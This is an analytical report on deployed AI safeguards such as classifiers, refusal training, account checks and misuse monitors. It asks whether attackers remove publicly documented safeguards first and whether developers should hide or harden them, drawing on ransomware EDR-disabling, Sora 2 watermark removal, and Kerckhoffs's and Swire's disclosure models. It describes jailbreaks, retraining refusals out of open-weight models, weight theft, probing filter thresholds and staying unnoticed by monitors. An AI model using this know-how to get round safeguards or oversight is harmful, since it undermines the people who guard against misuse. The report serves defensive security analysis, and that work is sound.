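# Publicly known AI safeguards: whether attackers remove them first, and whether to hide or harden them

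## Safeguards in deployed AI systems and how they fail

An AI safeguard is any measure meant to stop people from using an AI system for harm. These systems are mostly large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text that can answer questions, write computer code and carry out long tasks for a user. Skills that help a vaccine researcher or a network administrator can also help someone who wants to spread a disease or break into a bank. Developers therefore train their models to refuse some requests, and use other programs and staff to look for misuse. They also describe these safeguards in help articles, blog posts and system cards (the safety reports that accompany new models), all of which attackers can read. This report asks whether attackers use that knowledge to disable the safeguards first, and whether developers should hide the safeguards or build them to withstand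 someone who has read everything. The answers depend a good deal on where each safeguard runs and who controls the computer it runs on.

No safeguard works every time. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis by more than 100 experts, finds that attacks on safeguards succeed less often than they used to but still at a relatively high rate.

### One request, two models

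Suppose a person asks a hosted model for a working exploit (code that uses a software flaw to gain unauthorised access) for a program that hospitals use. A hosted model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, runs only on its provider's computers, and users reach it over the internet.

Account checks begin before a user sends a request. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) lists defences against fraudulent sign-ups, along with warnings and closures for accounts that break the rules. OpenAI also uses the account to decide how strict later safeguards should be. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers the first model it places at the "Critical" level of cyber capability on its own scale. According to the card, OpenAI reserves the most sensitive cyber work for vetted customers and sets the model to refuse more for accounts it considers risky.

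An input filter then checks the request. A filter, or classifier, is a separate program, often a smaller AI model, that reads requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as harmful. Developers train it on examples of what to allow and what to block. Anthropic's help article *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says that these checks run on every request and cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memory. It lists exploit generation as an example of a request that may trigger them. When that happens, the system passes the request to an older, less capable model and notifies the user.

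If the filter lets a request through, the model may still decline it. Refusal training changes the model's parameters (also called weights), the numbers that determine how it responds. OpenAI tested this safeguard without the filters, on prompts that automated attackers had composed to defeat earlier models. Astra refused 91.5% of the cyber prompts, so roughly one in twelve got past its training. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%, which understates its everyday performance because the prompts targeted earlier models.

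Output filters check an answer as the model generates it. OpenAI runs a two-stage check on all conversations: a fast classifier flags material related to biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, then a second model classifies the answer against a list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. For some higher-risk uses, another classifier monitors activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes while writing. If these suggest that harmful content is coming, the system holds the text back until a separate check clears it. OpenAI calls this system a misuse monitor, but it belongs with the output filters because it stops answers in real time.

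A monitor in the narrower sense watches use, often afterwards, and alerts staff or closes accounts. Anthropic summarises individual interactions and searches the summaries for behaviour that looks harmful only in aggregate. This matters for the hospital exploit because the person could ask for it in pieces, each permissible on its own, over several sessions or accounts. OpenAI includes that pattern in its threat model for cyberattacks. For biology, OpenAI says it is less worried about one answer getting past one layer, on the hypothesis that an attacker would need repeated, tailored help over many steps. That hypothesis is plausible for growing a pathogen, but it would be a poor guide where a single answer is enough to do the damage, as one good exploit might be.

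The same person could also download an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1, and make the same request on a home computer. Anyone can copy, run and change the parameters of an open-weight model.

| Safeguard | Hosted model | Open-weight model on the user's own computer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Account checks | Before the request, and again when the provider sets how strict to be | None at the moment of use |
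| Input filter | On the provider's servers | Only if the user installs one or leaves one in place |
| Refusal training | In the parameters, out of the user's reach | In the parameters, until the user changes them |
| Output filter | On the provider's servers | Only if the user installs one or leaves one in place |
| Later monitoring | By the provider's programs and staff | None |

Refusal training is the only one of the five safeguards that reliably comes with a downloaded model, and the user can work on removing it without interference. As Bengio and colleagues describe, a malicious user can retrain the model for a harmful purpose, delete code that the developer included to prevent harm, or undo the earlier safety training. The developer cannot take the release back. Model-sharing sites such as Hugging Face can delist a model, which deters many casual users, but anyone who kept a copy can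 still use and share it. A corrected version helps only if people install it, whereas the provider of a hosted model can change a filter for every user at once. Attackers who use open-weight models do give up some capability. In early 2026, Bengio and colleagues put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones.

Some deployments combine features of hosted and open-weight models. Some providers let customers fine-tune a hosted model by training it further on their own examples. This may change the model's behaviour, but the provider's filters and monitors stay in place. A company that offers an open-weight model from its own servers can also put account checks and filters back around it.

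### Removal and bypass

Removal means taking a safeguard out or switching it off, so that it no longer acts on any request. Bypass, which most people call jailbreaking, means getting a harmful answer while the safeguard is still running. If the attacker next sends a plainly harmful request with no trick in it, a bypassed safeguard still has its usual chance of catching the request, but a removed one does nothing.

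A universal jailbreak, a single technique that unblocks a whole class of harmful requests, bypasses a safeguard without removing it, so the provider can still repair the safeguard. Researchers at Amazon reported a way past the cyber safeguards of Fable 5, an Anthropic model. Anthropic responded with a new classifier that, by its own account in Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* also disputes how much the bypass exposed, reporting that the technique gave access only to routine defensive work and that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. The repair reached all users of the hosted model, which no developer could have managed for copies on other people's machines.

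Under this report's definitions, a user who downloads an open-weight model with a filter and deletes the code that runs the filter has removed a safeguard. He hasn't tricked the filter, and other people's copies are unaffected, but the filter no longer acts on any request on his computer. He has removed only the filter. The effects of refusal training are stored in the model's parameters, so the model may keep declining requests until he retrains it. A claim that someone "removed the safeguards" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which safeguard was removed and from which copy of the model.

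In the second case, a thief copies the parameters of a hosted model and runs them elsewhere without the provider's filters, which still work for the provider's customers. This counts as removal by separation, even though the stolen file never contained a filter, because the definition concerns the system the attacker ends up using, and that system has no filters. It is not a bypass, because no filter misjudged a request; the failure was in the security of the provider's servers. The stolen parameters still carry the model's refusal training, which the thief can attack as he would in any open-weight model.

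The second case was still hypothetical in December 2025, when Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights. But they warn that security at some companies may not hold against sophisticated attackers.

### What an attacker may know

An attacker may know that a safeguard exists, where it operates in the system, or how it makes decisions. These are separate facts, and calling a safeguard "publicly known" rarely means that all three are public.

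Developers freely disclose which safeguards they use. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists trained refusals, safety classifiers, and offline detection and disruption of threats in a single sentence. An attacker learns little from this beyond which obstacles to expect. A developer can also disclose a safeguard but hide when it acts. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes a weblog on AI, recorded the outcry over a passage in an Anthropic system card. The passage disclosed that the model would identify requests aimed at developing frontier language models and limit its effectiveness on them without notifying the user. Anthropic apologised and announced that flagged requests would visibly fall back to another model. The visible fallback is fairer to honest users, but it also lets anyone probing the filter see when it has flagged a request.

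A safeguard's location is the point at which it acts and the machine on which it runs. An attacker who knows the location can tell whether he can alter the safeguard directly. He can change parameters stored on his own disk. If a filter runs on the provider's servers, he can only try to get past it, even if he knows exactly where it is, unless he also breaks into the servers or has help inside the company.

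A safeguard decides what to block using written rules, thresholds and the classifier's parameters. Knowing these details helps an attacker more than knowing anything else about the safeguard, since someone with a copy of the classifier can test wordings in private before sending anything. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) outlines how such a classifier is built. Staff write a "constitution", a set of rules separating content to block from content to allow, and train the classifier on data developed from it. They set the boundary so that some very likely harmless requests are also blocked, as a safety margin. In August 2026 Anthropic redrew the boundary and cut biology-related interruptions by about 85% in its own tests. The public therefore knows that the boundary moved and in which direction, but not the text of the rules or the threshold.

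Anthropic's help article on Opus 5 is a fair sample of what a developer will tell. It names the four subjects that its classifiers cover:

- cybersecurity
- biology
- the development of frontier language models
- attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning

For cybersecurity, Anthropic's help article gives penetration testing as an example of a request that may trigger a switch, and scanning source code for flaws as an example of one that is allowed. It also explains that a block can come before or during an answer, and how legitimate researchers can apply for looser restrictions. It mentions that "account trust signals" play a part but does not list them. Elsewhere, Anthropic has published four categories of cyber requests, ranging from the most clearly dangerous to the most clearly benign.

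Anyone can usually look up that a publicly known safeguard exists and roughly where it sits in the system, but how it makes decisions is public only in outline. OpenAI discloses about this much for Astra, and describes its published account of the safeguards as a summary of an internal report with further details, some of them potentially useful to attackers. Bengio and colleagues note that developers vary widely in what they share. Kerckhoffs's principle, the rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key, implies that developers should plan for the undisclosed details to become known too.

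Attackers can learn something about where a safeguard's boundary lies from each request it blocks and each one the system answers. Anthropic charges for some requests that its filters stop before any output, including some in biology, and says it does so to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. Charging doesn't protect a filter that is released with an open-weight model, because anyone can download the filter, inspect it and test it offline as often as they like.

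### Who the attackers are

OpenAI's threat modelling for biology distinguishes lone individuals, non-state groups, state programmes and insiders, but its public version gives no budgets for them, so any estimate of what attackers can spend is rough. Four kinds of attacker cover most cases.

Curious users have an ordinary account or a downloaded model, a free evening and enough money for a subscription. They mostly try tricks that others have published. Bengio and colleagues judge that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards even from an open-weight model, so modest obstacles are quite effective against this group.

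Criminals are after profit, and they can keep attacking a safeguard for as long as they expect the profit to exceed the cost. They can spend weeks on the work and use bought or stolen accounts. OpenAI includes compromised accounts of trusted customers among the threats it plans for, because those accounts have looser restrictions. Criminals also don't need a particular model, so if a hosted one proves too troublesome, they can switch to an open-weight one that is good enough.

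An expert group, such as a few trained biologists or security researchers, may have months to work and enough money to rent the computers needed to retrain an open-weight model. Its main asset is knowledge of the field. Anthropic warns that sophisticated actors can make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research, which is hard to catch with a filter that has to let real research through. Experts can also tell whether an answer is correct. OpenAI's risk levels for biology distinguish helping a novice with a known threat ("High") from helping an expert with a new one ("Critical").

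A state can work for years, with intelligence services and a budget that no private group can match. It can realistically aim to steal a model's parameters, and Bengio and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers. Some states may also have a motive. Anthropic cites a 2026 assessment by the US intelligence agencies that several states likely maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes.

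Insiders don't belong to any single level of this scale, because their advantage is access. An employee may know the criteria a filter uses or be able to switch it off, and a criminal, an expert group or a state could each try to recruit one.

OpenAI thinks it likely that some universal jailbreaks will exist for any model of this type, and aims to make finding them take considerable time and effort. How much this protects a model depends on the attacker. Needing a month of skilled work will deter nearly every curious user, but a state could routinely fund that work.

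## The claim that attackers remove known safeguards first

The argument for this claim has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Attackers learn where a safeguard sits, because its developer has described it in public.
2. They can take it out without losing what they want from the system.
3. They deal with the cheapest obstacle first.
4. So known safeguards go first.

Each premise holds for some systems and fails for others, and even together they don't quite deliver the conclusion.

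### The premises

Attackers also learn about safeguards that nobody has described. Anyone whose request is blocked by a filter learns that the filter exists. If people find undocumented safeguards by using a system, publication does little to set the documented ones apart. Publication does save attackers the search, though, which matters most for those least able to do it. A curious user may read a help article but never run a systematic series of test requests. Some safeguards, such as monitors, also give no sign when they act, so a published description could be the only warning an attacker gets before the provider closes his account.

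The argument assumes that attackers can remove a safeguard, which is false when they can't reach it, as with the filters on a hosted model. Even a safeguard they can reach may be hard to remove without damaging the capabilities they want. Refusal training affects the same parameters that hold a model's knowledge of chemistry or programming, so clumsy retraining could damage that knowledge too. A defender of the argument can reply that attackers choose their targets, and those who want removable safeguards will download an open-weight model and accept lower capability. That seems right, but it changes the claim, because which safeguards attackers remove first then depends on where the safeguards run rather than on what the developer has published.

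Attackers want the easiest route, which may not pass through the safeguard. Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026) covers 661 computer intrusions that the security company handled between November 2024 and October 2025. About 67% of the root causes were compromised identities, which include stolen or guessed passwords, and in 29% of cases the responders found systems with no protection. An intruder on an unprotected machine has no safeguard to remove. Similarly, someone attacking an AI system might use a trusted customer's stolen account or pick a model with fewer safeguards.

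Sometimes, however, attackers have no quiet way past a safeguard. *EDR killers explained*, ESET's study of the tools that criminals use to shut down security software, gives the example of ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment. Encryption changes many files in a short time, which is hard to hide, and the criminals would have to hide every new version of their program afresh. Shutting down the security software just beforehand takes less work. A narrower version of the premise therefore holds, which is that attackers remove a safeguard when doing so is easier than hiding from it or going around it.

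There is also a gap in the logic, because the word "known" does no work after the first premise. Let *s* be the cost of discovering a hidden safeguard, and let *r* be the cost of removing a safeguard once the attacker has found it. A published safeguard costs him roughly *r*(known), and a hidden one costs *s* + *r*(hidden). He starts with the published one only if

*r*(known) < *s* + *r*(hidden).

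Suppose a published safeguard takes 30 days to remove, while a hidden one takes two days to find and one to remove. An attacker who suspects the hidden safeguard exists would start with it. Publicity decides the order only when finding the hidden safeguard takes longer than the difference between the two removal times.

### Three readings of "first"

People could mean at least three things by the claim, and each needs its own evidence.

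| Reading | What it asserts | Evidence it needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Timing | Known safeguards fail earliest | The date on which each safeguard in a system failed, including the hidden ones |
| Cause | Known safeguards fail because the developer publicised them | Systems that differ in publicity but are otherwise alike |
| Survival | Known safeguards fail while unknown ones keep working | A full list of the hidden safeguards, and whether each still works |

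One reading can be true when others are false. If attackers remove a documented filter on Monday and an undocumented one on Wednesday, the timing reading is true and the survival reading is false. If they removed the documented filter first because that only required deleting one line of code, the causal reading is also false.

Outsiders can hardly check the survival reading, because only the developer knows which hidden safeguards existed. The public mostly hears about a hidden safeguard when somebody finds it, so outsiders can't count the ones that still work or that failed without anyone noticing.

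A developer deciding what to publish needs to know whether publishing a safeguard causes it to fail earlier. Known safeguards could fail first, and hidden ones survive, just because developers documented their weakest safeguards. If so, keeping those safeguards secret wouldn't make them stronger.

### Two identical systems

Suppose a developer releases two copies of an open-weight model, A and B, with the same filter, but only copy A comes with a page explaining what the filter does and which file contains it. Two equally skilled groups of attackers, who don't communicate with each other, get one copy each. Group A reads the page and deletes the filter in ten minutes. Group B notices that something is blocking requests, looks through the files and deletes the filter that afternoon. Documenting the filter shortened its protection by a few hours, and even that difference disappears for later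 attackers once somebody in group B posts the method online.

Suppose the developer runs both filters on its own servers and still documents only one. Neither group can delete either filter, though the documentation might help group A look for a bypass. Across the four cases, the filter's location determines whether attackers remove it, and documentation slightly changes when they do.

That result depends on the filter revealing itself when it blocks something. If a silent monitor replaces the filter, group A, who have read about it, will take care to look harmless, while group B won't and will lose their accounts. Publicity does weaken the safeguard in this case, but by helping attackers bypass it rather than by leading them to remove it. The causal reading is therefore most plausible for safeguards that depend on surprise.

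Widely used systems tend to have the best documentation and the most attackers, so it is hard to separate the effect of documentation from that of popularity. MITRE's *Disable or Modify Tools* (2026) lists more than a hundred hacking groups, campaigns and malicious programs that have tampered with security tools or settings. About thirty of its entries mention Microsoft Defender, the antivirus program that comes with Windows. Microsoft documents Defender thoroughly, but an attacker who expects to find it on most Windows computers would learn to switch it off even if Microsoft had published nothing about it. Isolating the effect of documentation would require comparing products that are equally popular and equally easy to disable but not equally well documented.

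Data on software flaws are some help here, because a flaw has a date on which it becomes public. In 52 cases where Sophos could confirm which flaw the attackers had used, the median gap between the vendor's warning or patch and the attack was 322 days. More than two-thirds of those cases involved a single flaw, so the median is a poor guide to flaws in general. According to Positive Technologies' *M‑Trends 2026 report* (2026), the incident-response company Mandiant estimates that attackers now start to exploit a flaw seven days before its disclosure or patch, on average. The two figures probably measure different things, since Sophos counts up to the attack on each victim, and many victims are slow to install patches. Attacks did not promptly follow publicity in Sophos's cases, and they often began before it in Mandiant's. However, Cisco Talos' *From the field to the report and back again*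 cites a flaw known as React2Shell as having shortened the time between disclosure and exploitation. These findings apply only loosely to safeguards, because a flaw is an opening that vendors usually close after publicising it, while a safeguard is an obstacle that stays in place after publication.

### Intruders who switch off security software

Ransomware offers the closest precedent for the claim. Many organisations run endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which monitors each computer for signs of an attack. Companies sell these products openly, so criminals can study them.

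MITRE, an American non-profit, records such behaviour in ATT&CK, its public catalogue of attackers' techniques. The catalogue used to list "Impair Defenses" under a broad category for avoiding detection. MITRE split that category in April 2026, according to Positive Technologies' *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update* (2026), into "Stealth", where the security tools keep running but miss the attack, and "Defense Impairment", where the attacker disrupts the tools themselves. D3 Security's *MITRE ATT&CK v19 Drops April 28* adds that MITRE merged the old entry into "Disable or Modify Tools". The split is close to the distinction between bypass and removal, but the second category is wider than removal, since MITRE's *Defense Impairment* includes weakening a tool, erasing its logs, and faking its display so that it seems to be working normally.

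The most useful figures come from Cisco Talos, the threat-research arm of the network company Cisco. In the ransomware cases that its incident responders handled in 2024, according to Cisco Talos' *2024 Year in Review* (2025), the outcomes were:

- attackers removed security software in 48% of cases
- they tried and failed in 4%
- they did not try in 31%
- the responders could not tell in 17%

Attackers thus succeeded in about 92% of the cases where Talos recorded an attempt with a known outcome. Their true success rate is probably lower, because victims call in responders when an attack has made progress, and an intruder who failed to disable the software and gave up may never have become a case. There is no comparable percentage for 2026, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Groups Increasingly Deploy EDR Kill Techniques* (2026) reports a finding by the security vendor Halcyon that shutting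 down EDR software before encryption has become standard practice among leading groups.

The claim that attackers remove the safeguard "first" holds if "first" means before the main damage, but not if it means before they get past any other safeguard. Talos describes the disabling as happening early in an operation, while ESET places it near the end, after the intruder has gained high privileges on the machine and sometimes seconds before encryption. The two accounts are easier to reconcile for the fastest attacks, since Halcyon found that two groups sometimes went from break-in to ransomware in under an hour. Either way, the intruder has usually got past another well-known safeguard by then. Talos found that attackers entered through valid accounts in 69% of the 2024 cases, which means that the login check was still running and let them in.

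ESET's account of costs fits the argument's third premise well. The company tracks almost 90 disabling tools in active use. Fifteen are freely available, including legitimate security utilities that criminals have repurposed. Listed prices for commercial tools range from hundreds to thousands of dollars. The tools mostly need high privileges, so they are of no use to an attacker who hasn't yet broken in. Once inside, an attacker can disable every layer of a security product with a single tool, and can try another if the first fails. ESET has seen one gang, Warlock, use dozens in a single intrusion.

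Many of these tools work from a list of named products, which criminals adjust to suit their targets, so less famous software might escape a particular tool if it is missing from the list. MITRE's entry includes SUNBURST, the malicious program in the 2020 SolarWinds espionage campaign, which checked for security software against a built-in list. The lists can be long. Center for Internet Security's *Prominent Qilin Ransomware Leveraging Tool to Disable Endpoint Security Products* (2026) reports Talos's assessment that one gang's tool can neutralise over 300 EDR products. Nobody can infer from such lists how a truly unknown defence would fare, because investigators compile them from the attackers' side. ESET, Talos and Halcyon describe what attackers did to the products they encountered, but none of the three compared similar products that differed only in how much the public knew about them.

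Many intruders leave security software alone. Cisco Talos' *Ransomware in 2025* describes criminals who log in, explore the network and use the same remote-access tools as the victim's own administrators. The security vendor Picus examined more than 1.1 million malicious files from 2025, and Infosecurity Magazine's *"Digital Parasite" Warning as Attackers Favor Stealth for Extortion* reports that the most common technique, at 30%, was hiding malicious code inside trusted programs. Hive Security's *Digital parasite attacker tradecraft 2026*, a blog post on the same research, gives a second-hand figure of 14.18% for impairing defences. Spies have particular reason to avoid detection. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* describes espionage groups that stay on unmonitored network equipment to avoid security software entirely.

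The attacker's goal explains much of this variation. An attacker who encrypts a company's files will set off alarms, so disabling the alarms helps. A thief copying documents over several months would only draw attention by disabling them, because a security program that suddenly stops reporting is a warning to the people who run it.

The parallel with AI safeguards is imperfect because the two kinds of attacker start with different levels of control over the machine. A ransomware gang has to break into someone else's computer and gain high privileges before it can tamper with the security software, and the owner may be watching. The user of an open-weight model has full control from the start and nobody watching, so he has no reason to prefer stealth. In that respect, the problem is worse for open-weight models than the ransomware precedent suggests.

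The claim overstates the problem for hosted models. An ordinary customer has far fewer privileges than the disabling tools require. Such a customer is more like an intruder who hides, so MITRE's "Stealth" category is the better comparison.

Security software is also a separate program, so a criminal can shut it down without damaging the files he wants to encrypt. An attacker can likewise remove a filter shipped alongside an open-weight model without damaging the model. Refusal training is less separable, because the attacker has to undo it inside the model he wants to use.

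### The Sora 2 watermark

On September 30, 2025, OpenAI released Sora 2, a model that generates short videos from written descriptions. At launch, every video carried a visible watermark, a small cartoon cloud with eyes. This safeguard let viewers know that the video wasn't real footage.

Tools for removing Sora 2's watermark appeared within a week. 404 Media's *Sora 2 Watermark Removers Flood the Web* found half a dozen websites that offered to remove it. Its reporters tried three, and all of them produced a clean video in seconds from only a copy of the file. Slashdot relayed the story under the same title on October 7. Hany Farid, a specialist in manipulated images at the University of California, Berkeley, told 404 Media that he had expected this, because people had released such tools within hours of earlier models coming out. He was describing earlier models, so his remark doesn't show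 when the first tool for Sora appeared.

OpenAI had announced the watermark in its launch post, so this was a publicly known safeguard that failed early. But the announcement probably made little difference, because the people building removal tools didn't need it. They could see the mark and its position in any Sora video, and could tell at once whether they had removed it. Many users may also have wanted the logo gone because it spoiled the picture.

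The same launch post allows a rough test of the causal reading, because OpenAI also described two other measures in it. One was C2PA metadata, an industry-standard signature embedded in the video file that records where it came from. The other was a set of internal search tools that can trace a video back to Sora, "with high accuracy" according to OpenAI. All three measures had the same publicity but fared differently. The watermark came off in seconds, and Rachel Tobac, who runs SocialProof Security, told 404 Media that she had seen tools defeat the metadata too. The search tools run on OpenAI's side, where users can't remove them, and 404 Media reports no case of anyone doing so. An altered video might still escape them, but that would be a bypass rather than a removal.

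The three safeguards were about equally well known, but the two in the user's own file were removed and the one on OpenAI's computers stayed in place. This pattern fits ease of removal better than publicity, though three safeguards on one product are a small sample. It can't settle the survival reading, because if OpenAI also put a hidden mark in the videos, only OpenAI would know whether it had survived.

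The number of videos without a watermark is a poor measure of how many people used the removal tools. 404 Media describes an AI-generated clip of a woman proposing to a stranger on the subway, one copy of which drew almost 5 million likes on TikTok. It had no watermark, but the article doesn't establish whether anyone had removed one. According to Roboin Blog's *OpenAI removes watermarks from Sora-generated videos* (2025), users began reporting around October 11 that OpenAI was leaving the watermark off some new videos without announcing it. If they were right, some of the unmarked Sora videos circulating after that date never had a watermark to remove.

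## Secrecy as a defence

Arguments about hiding a defence usually start from Kerckhoffs's principle, which Auguste Kerckhoffs set out in *La cryptographie militaire* in 1883. The telegraph had greatly increased the number of messages that armies needed to protect, and field units could not be sure of keeping large codebooks out of enemy hands. Kerckhoffs therefore wanted a cipher that would stay secure even if the enemy captured it. Only the key had to stay secret, and the correspondents had to be able to remember it and change it at will.

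The American mathematician Claude Shannon put the principle more bluntly in 1949: "the enemy knows the system". He meant that designers should expect the enemy to learn the whole design immediately. In 2009, the computer scientist Steven Bellovin explained this as designing a system assuming that opponents know it in detail. He recalled a former American official telling him it was standard to assume that the first unit of any new device went straight to the Kremlin.

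Kerckhoffs's wording allows for a period before the enemy captures a system when keeping its design secret still helps, while Shannon assumes there is no such period. A developer who hides how a filter works is mostly hoping to gain time before attackers find out.

### Keys and designs

A key is a short string of numbers that a user feeds into a cipher whose design is public. *Security by Obscurity*, a blog post from Princeton's technology-policy centre (CITP), gives two reasons why keys make better secrets than designs. People can use different keys at different times and places, so losing one does limited damage, but they can't easily vary the algorithm. And if a computer picks the key at random, anyone can calculate how much work it would take to guess it. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. Nobody can make the same calculation for a secret design, because nobody knows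 which designs an attacker will think of.

Suppose a million devices use the same cipher. If a spy learns one device's key, the device's owner replaces that key. But if the cipher was safe only because its algorithm was secret, and the spy learns the algorithm, somebody has to design a new one, test it and install it on all million devices.

Kerckhoffs's principle allows a design to be kept secret, as long as its security doesn't depend on the secrecy. Governments keep some of the ciphers for their classified messages secret, but those ciphers may be secure without the secrecy. Sometimes secrecy is the only defence available. Princeton CITP concedes this with the example of a troopship, whose route a navy has to hide because it can't encrypt the ship. AI developers likewise have to depend on hiding their safeguards unless some part of a safeguard can function as a cryptographic key.

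### Candidates for a key in an AI safeguard

A good key is easy to replace, takes a calculable amount of work to guess, and can be used without being revealed. A filter has several secret parts that might meet these criteria.

An attacker doesn't need to guess a filter's parameters to get past it, although they are the part of the filter most like a key. They are a long list of numbers on the provider's servers, and the provider can replace them by retraining the filter, which takes data, computing time and fresh testing. Someone with a nearly correct key to a good cipher still can't read the message, but a filter lets through any request it misclassifies, and many different wordings might work. The number of possible parameter settings therefore doesn't show how long an attack will take. Retraining may not help much either, because two filters trained on the same rules and similar examples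 will probably share many mistakes, so a wording that got past the old filter may get past the new one.

The threshold is the score above which the filter blocks a request. A provider can change it in seconds, but only within a narrow range, because a threshold that is too low blocks honest users and one that is too high lets harmful requests through. If there were 1,000 usable settings and each test request halved the possibilities, an attacker would find the right one in ten requests, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. An attacker who can't see the scores would need more than ten, but far fewer than guessing a cipher key would take. The attacker may not need to know the threshold, because a request that scores very low gets through at any usable setting.

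The provider could also train several filters and pick one at random for each request. This comes closest to a real key, because the choice is fresh every time and anyone can calculate the odds. Suppose an attacker's prompt gets past two of five filters. His chance of success is 40% on one try and about 78% over three tries (1 − 0.6³), so the randomness hardly slows him down if failed attempts have no consequences. If the provider closes an account at the first block, he loses one and a half accounts on average before he succeeds, which might matter to him.

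Running all five filters on every request would stop that wording, but it would also take more computing and block more honest users. If each filter wrongly blocks 1% of harmless requests, choosing one at random still blocks 1%, while running all five could block up to 5%. Random choice therefore makes the defence somewhat less predictable without blocking more honest users, though an attacker still has a one-in-five chance of guessing which filter he will meet.

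The best keys in a hosted system are probably ordinary ones, such as the passwords of vetted customers whose accounts have looser restrictions. A provider can reset a password in a minute and calculate how long a random one would take to guess. However, intrusion figures from Sophos and Cisco Talos suggest that attackers usually steal passwords rather than guess them. A strong password also protects the account without making the filter more accurate.

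No part of a filter works like a cryptographic key, so a developer who hides a filter's details is hiding its design and has to consider how long that design will stay secret.

### Swire's model

In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), Peter Swire, a law professor and former chief counsellor for privacy in the Clinton administration, argued that whether to hide a defence depends on how much disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. The programmers' slogan "there is no security through obscurity" and the soldiers' slogan "loose lips sink ships" seem to contradict each other, but Swire argued that each is right under different conditions.

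| | Disclosure helps defenders little | Disclosure helps defenders a lot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Disclosure helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Disclosure helps attackers a lot** | Military | Information sharing |

There is evidence that attackers gain something from disclosure. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, an empirical study of software flaws, compared fully disclosed flaws with flaws that their finders had disclosed in a limited way. After full disclosure, attacks spread faster and reached more of the target population, and the risk of a first attack rose. People who favour openness tend to assume that attackers gain little. When critics objected in 1851 to the locksmith Alfred Hobbs showing the public how to pick the best locks of the day, he replied that criminals "know already much more than we can teach them".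 The study's results are hard to reconcile with the idea that attackers already know everything, although the size of the effect may not carry over to filters, because the study looked at flaws rather than safeguards.

Disclosure also helps defenders. In *Security Through Obscurity Considered Dangerous*, Bellovin and Bush (2002) argued that people are less likely to repair a flaw if it stays hidden. Their example was a weakness in the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses. Security professionals had withheld information about the weakness, and attackers may have known about it long before most defenders did. Bellovin and Bush thought the secrecy had probably delayed the development of cryptographic protection for the system.

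#### Hidden pits

How much disclosure helps attackers depends on what they could find out anyway. In an earlier draft, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001), Swire used the example of a pit covered with leaves. A trespasser who doesn't know about the pit may well fall in, but if he survives he will walk around it next time and can tell his friends where it is. Whether a hidden defence works therefore depends on:

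- how many times attackers can try
- how much they learn from each attempt
- whether they share what they learn
- whether the defender changes the defence in between

A defender who fills in old pits and digs new ones at unpredictable times makes the attackers' map useless, so every attack is like the first one. Swire also distinguished pits from hidden cameras. Everyone nearby learns about a pit when somebody falls in, but an intruder can walk past a hidden camera many times without noticing it.

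Dave Aitel, a security specialist, objected that Swire's model is of little use for software, because an attacker can run any program as often as he likes. Swire replied, in an exchange that Aitel posted to a security mailing list (*Security & Obscurity*, 2004), that this isn't always possible, because the program may be running on somebody else's system, where the attacker has no continuous access. Aitel's objection applies to a filter that ships with an open-weight model, while Swire's reply applies to a hosted filter.

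#### A hosted filter

Attackers can try a hosted filter many times, but not without limit. In 2001 Swire cited a US military report that its computers were attacked more than 10,000 times a month, and argued that a trap that works ten times won't keep working at that rate. A popular AI model probably receives many more probing requests than that. The provider can discourage repeated attempts by charging for blocked requests, as Anthropic does for some, or by closing accounts.

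How much attackers learn from each attempt is harder to judge. They learn from a visible block immediately, but may learn little from a monitor that reads conversations later, at least until the provider closes an account and its owner wonders which conversation caused it. Shostack, in *Swire on Disclosure*, warned that defenders find it hard to estimate how much attackers learn, and make bad decisions when they underestimate it. Swire agreed in a comment under the post, naming surveillance as the one clear case. Shostack also suggested that attackers need only sufficient information, not all of it. This applies strongly to filters, because an attacker who can find one gap doesn't need to reconstruct the whole boundary between allowed and blocked requests.

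Attackers often share what they find. Bellovin and Bush observed that people in parts of the hacker world gain status by giving away flaws, so knowledge of them spreads fast. Swire compared this to video games, where players post the solution to a hard level online almost as soon as the game comes out. The incentives are a little different for a hosted filter, because the provider can read the same forums and repair the weakness. A criminal who makes money from a bypass therefore has good reason to keep it secret, and other attackers then have to find it themselves.

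A hosted provider's biggest advantage is that it can change the defence, for example by replacing a filter for every user overnight. This only works if the new filter makes different mistakes from the old one.

Swire concluded that disclosure helps defenders most when many separate users have to protect themselves and nobody can order them to install a fix. People running copies of an open-weight model are in that position, whereas a company hosting a model installs every repair itself, much as a military command would. His model therefore supports hiding thresholds and rules more strongly for a hosted provider than for the developer of an open-weight filter. But secrecy also prevents other developers from copying a good defence and outside experts from criticising a bad one.

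A provider's judgement about what to keep secret deserves some scepticism. In his 2001 draft, Swire argued that companies with monopoly power will try to hide more than is best for society, and that government agencies, which face no market test, have strong incentives to do the same. An AI developer might hide a filter's rules because attackers would exploit them, or because the rules would embarrass it. Outsiders can't easily tell which reason applies, and this is part of the case for the disclosure rules covered in a later section.

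### Attackers with limited skill

The computer scientist Dusko Pavlovic challenged the principle more fundamentally in *Gaming Security by Obscurity*. He started from an earlier change in how cryptographers modelled attackers. Shannon wanted ciphers that would hold against someone with unlimited computing power. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, who helped to found modern cryptography in the 1970s, assumed that computing power is limited, so a cipher could count as secure if breaking it would take more time than any real attacker has.

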